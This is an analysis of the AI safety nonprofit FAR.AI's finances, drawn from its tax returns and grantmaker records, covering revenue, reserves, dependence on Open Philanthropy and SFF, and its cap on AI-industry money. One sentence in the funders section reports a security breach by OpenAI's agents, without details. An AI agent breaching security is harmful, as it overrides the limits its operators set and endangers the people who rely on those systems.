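FAR.AI's Forms 990 contain the financial figures that its updates left out. Revenue tripled between 2023 and 2024. At the end of each year, FAR.AI held enough to cover more than two years of spending at that year's rate. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended most of the money. FAR.AI has since found other funders, but it depended on Open Philanthropy more in 2025 than in any earlier year.

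The figures below come from Siviq, a website that republishes data from the returns. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes.

| | 2022 (from October) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,507,686 | $8,076,314 | $24,293,765 |
| Spending | About $14,000 | $2,800,898 | $8,602,996 |
| Net assets at year end | About $1,494,000 | $6,769,098 | $22,459,867 |
| Restricted part | – | $1,425,952 | $14,797,659 |
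| Unrestricted part | – | $5,343,146 | $7,662,208 |

The approximate figures for 2022 are calculated from the later ones. They leave out most of FAR.AI's costs that year, which are in its sponsor's accounts.

### What FAR.AI spent its money on

In 2024 FAR.AI spent $2.96 million on research, $1.96 million on events, $1.46 million on regranting, $1.14 million on FAR.Labs and $1.09 million on management. It reported no fundraising costs, which is plausible for an organisation with a few large funders, although someone must have spent time on grant applications.

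The return also helps show how much of FAR.Labs' cost its members paid, which the 2023 update left open. FAR.AI earned $429,091 from all its services in 2024. Even if all of that came from FAR.Labs members, their fees would have covered only 38% of the cost of the space, with donors paying the rest.

All the regranting money went to Europe, which fits the grant to Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich, so FAR.AI had paid nothing to American grantees, such as Nicholas Tomlin, by the end of 2024.

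Some of the spending was for other people's projects. One of FAR.AI's best-paid employees had the title "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director", probably for the Safe AI Forum.

### Why revenue was so high in 2024

American accounting rules generally require a charity to record a firm promise of money as revenue in the year the funder makes it, even if the money is for several years. The charity records the costs later, as it does the work. A large grant can therefore produce a big surplus in its first year and deficits afterwards, without any change in the charity's underlying financial position.

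FAR.AI's 2024 revenue of $24.3 million seems to include the whole $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it for regranting, of which it had passed on only $1.46 million. The remaining $10.5 million would account for about 70% of its restricted net assets at the end of the year.

Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for general support, FAR.Futures and FAR.Labs had a similar effect. If FAR.AI recorded all $5.66 million in 2024, about $3.5 million of that year's revenue was for later years. Without this money and the regranting award, revenue would have been about $8.8 million, not much more than the $8.1 million of 2023. Spending is a better guide to how fast FAR.AI grew. Spending excluding grants to others rose from $2.8 million to $7.1 million.

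### Did FAR.AI need the money it asked for in 2023?

In December 2023 FAR.AI asked donors to help it hire up to five technical staff instead of one or two. At the end of that month it had net assets of $6.8 million, equal to 2.4 years of spending at the 2023 rate. It apparently could have made all five hires without the donors' help.

Donor restrictions explain little of the gap, since they covered only $1.4 million. FAR.AI could use the remaining $5.3 million, or 1.9 years of spending, as it liked.

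The 2024 tax return is a better guide to what a hire cost than the 2022 job advertisements. FAR.AI paid one research scientist $144,055 and one research engineer $141,298, including benefits. It also spent $1.9 million on information technology, more than the $1.6 million it paid in wages to everyone except its officers. Most of the technology spending was presumably on computing for experiments.

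If each new researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing, four extra hires would have raised FAR.AI's spending from $2.8 million to $4.0 million a year. At that rate, its unrestricted money would have lasted 16 months without new funding.

Planned growth better explains the request. FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, and at that rate its net assets at the end of 2023 would have lasted only 0.8 years. Its unrestricted money would have covered about nine months of spending, excluding regranting. An organisation expecting to grow this quickly had good reason to be careful about taking on permanent salaries.

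However, FAR.AI may not have expected to grow so quickly when it wrote the request. Much of the new spending followed grants that Open Philanthropy made from April 2024. If FAR.AI was planning for a budget of $4 million or $5 million, it had enough money for more than a year and was being quite cautious.

FAR.AI did not end up needing its reserves. Its unrestricted net assets grew by $2.3 million in 2024, even though its spending tripled. A small donation in December 2023 therefore probably made little difference to how many people it could afford to hire in 2024.

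The returns leave some doubt about this. They give year-end balances, so some of the money may have arrived after FAR.AI published its request. They also don't show which future grants FAR.AI was counting on, whether its board had set aside some of the unrestricted money for a particular purpose, or whether it had trouble finding good candidates.

### Who actually paid

The public version of FAR.AI's tax return leaves out donors' names. But many American grantmakers must list their grants in their own returns, and Grantable has used those returns to find 25 payments to FAR.AI, totaling $31.5 million.

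The three largest entries on its list are National Philanthropic Trust ($14.6 million), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($10.8 million) and Founders Pledge ($2.0 million), which together account for 87% of the total. All three handle money for other donors, often through donor-advised funds, so another person or foundation usually chose to fund FAR.AI. For instance, the $524,000 that Founders Pledge paid in 2022 was almost certainly Tallinn's grant.

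Adding these payments to the grants that Open Philanthropy and SFF announced would therefore count much of the money twice. The two funders recommended about $26.0 million through 2024. Adding Grantable's $31.5 million brings the total to about $57.5 million, which is more than FAR.AI's total revenue of $33.9 million from 2022 to 2024.

Open Philanthropy's grants reached FAR.AI by more than one route. Good Ventures paid some of them directly, including $49,500 for the Inverse Scaling Prize and $645,750 for the projects that Perez mentored. Others, such as the $625,000 grant in 2022, probably came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Since SFF also keeps a fund there, the foundation's later payments, such as $4,187,013 in 2023, could combine money from both funders.

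Grantable lists a payment of $14,420,253 from National Philanthropic Trust under 2025, but the Trust's accounting year ends in June, so it may have made this payment in the second half of 2024. That would explain why the payments listed under 2024 come to only $8.2 million, while FAR.AI reported contributions of $23.3 million. The Trust's payment is also the only one listed that is large enough to include the whole $12 million for regranting.

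### Smaller donors

Grantable's list includes nine payers besides those three intermediaries, and besides Good Ventures and FAR.AI's old sponsor. Those nine gave FAR.AI a total of $1.9 million, about 6% of the money on the list.

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the clearest example of an independent donor, gave $300,000 in 2024, a little over 1% of FAR.AI's contributions that year. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, gave $107,110 for research in 2024, and the John and Daria Barry Foundation gave $100,000 for AI safety research in 2025.

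Some of the nine were also intermediaries. Vanguard Charitable, which paid $422,985 over two years, runs donor-advised funds. Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit behind Manifund, paid $400,100 specifically for computing and other costs of Perez's research.

Every.org, a website through which people donate to charities, passed on $158,891 to FAR.AI in 2023, about 2% of the contributions FAR.AI received that year. This is the best available sign of how much the general public gave, though most of it could have come from one or two people.

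### How much influence did the main funders have?

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, SFF and Lightspeed Grants awarded FAR.AI about $5.0 million, equal to 65% of the contributions on its tax return. Open Philanthropy's share was only 13%. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's awards equaled 82% of contributions, or 62% without the money for regranting. These shares are approximate because FAR.AI may have recorded some awards in a different year.

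A funder this large can influence an organisation without giving it instructions. FAR.AI's leaders would naturally consider what Open Philanthropy was likely to support when planning new work, and they would have had to make large cuts if it had stopped giving. FAR.AI's events and regranting both grew in 2024, after Open Philanthropy had given it money specifically for them.

But FAR.AI was already running workshops and a coworking space before the largest grants arrived, so it may have asked for money for work it already wanted to do. Nothing in the public record shows that a funder changed FAR.AI's research findings or stopped it from publishing them. FAR.AI also had some protection against a sudden loss of support. Several grants ran for two or three years, and its unrestricted money at the end of 2024 could have covered about 13 months of spending, excluding regranting.

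The funders' own wealth is another concern. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. Stan's main example is Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's agents and has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

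The argument applies to FAR.AI too, since Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021. FAR.AI could therefore have some indirect financial dependence on a company whose models it might test. It is hard to say how much, because both men were already rich and had been giving money away for years.

### The 10% cap on money from AI companies

FAR.AI's consulting policy, set out in *We are committed to transparency*, aims to protect its independence from the industry by allowing no more than 10% of its yearly revenue to come from for-profit AI developers or charities acting on their behalf. FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish what it learns, unless the information is confidential, and has turned down contracts that would have limited this right.

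FAR.AI seems to have been well below the cap. Its income from services, including any FAR.Labs fees, was 4.2% of revenue in 2023 and 1.8% in 2024. It has promised to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for AI companies, but the policy page doesn't include a figure.

Because the cap is a percentage of total revenue, it rises whenever FAR.AI gets a large grant. The cap for 2024 was about $2.4 million, and half of that was due to the $12 million FAR.AI received to give to other people. A cap based on FAR.AI's own spending would be stricter.

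It is also unclear which charities the cap covers. FAR.AI received a grant from the AI Safety Fund to study how well language models' defences hold up against attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's backers, along with Tallinn, Packard and other philanthropists. The Forum, which those four companies founded, has managed the fund since 2025. FAR.AI was one of 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million, an average of around $450,000 each. A grant of that size would be less than 2% of FAR.AI's 2024 revenue and far below the cap.

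The cap does nothing about dependence on philanthropic funders, which was much greater.

### Did the funding become more diverse in 2025?

FAR.AI responded to that problem by finding more funders. It said in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that diversified funding would help it stay independent and cope with changes in the funding environment. Besides Coefficient Giving and SFF, it named Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

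FAR.AI had several funders, but nearly all its money seems to have come from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a three-year Open Philanthropy grant of $28,675,000, made in September 2025. That is about $9.6 million a year, more than FAR.AI spent in all of 2024. Longterm Wiki also lists $6.7 million from Open Philanthropy for field building in April 2025.

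These two grants total $35.4 million, which is enough on its own to account for FAR.AI's figure of "over $30 million". FAR.AI did not publish an exact total, but Open Philanthropy's share was probably at least three quarters. A smaller share would mean a total of more than $47 million, which FAR.AI would be unlikely to describe as "over $30 million".

The purposes of Open Philanthropy's grants also match FAR.AI's plan. FAR.AI said the combined support would pay for more researchers, a technical governance team, fellowships and internships, and more events. Open Philanthropy's September grant was for the first three, and its April grant was for field building. FAR.AI could probably have carried out much of the plan with Open Philanthropy's money alone.

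The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) contributed much less. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $919,000 from Tallinn for FAR.AI, of which $200,000 was an ordinary grant. The other $719,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors also gave. SFF introduced these pledges partly to make organisations less dependent on it.

Tallinn's matching pledge gave small donors a better reason to support FAR.AI than they had in 2023. SFF offered matching rates such as $0.50, $1 or $3 for each dollar from outside donors. To claim the whole pledge, FAR.AI would have had to raise $719,000 at the $1 rate, or about $240,000 at the $3 rate. The rate it received and the amount it claimed are not public.

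The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) simulated average Recommender accounted for $676,000 of the recommendation, more than it gave any other organisation on the list. This suggests that many of the Recommenders thought fairly well of FAR.AI but few put it near the top. SFF calculated in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) that FAR.AI would have received another $250,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and $610,000 if it had been $15 million larger. The Recommenders may not have known about Open Philanthropy's September grant when they judged FAR.AI.

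The new funders overlap with the old ones. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, for example, both also support the AI Safety Fund. Some of Schmidt Sciences' direct support may have been for Gleave personally, since it chose him for a fellowship (*Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, 2025).

### Funding news from 2026

In July 2026, FAR.AI opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States, which it called its "Asia Center of Excellence" in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). It had said in January that it wanted to hold workshops in Asia. Singapore's Economic Development Board, a government agency, republished the announcement, but this does not mean that the government helped pay for the office.

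The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 grant rounds and planned to announce its recommendations in the autumn.
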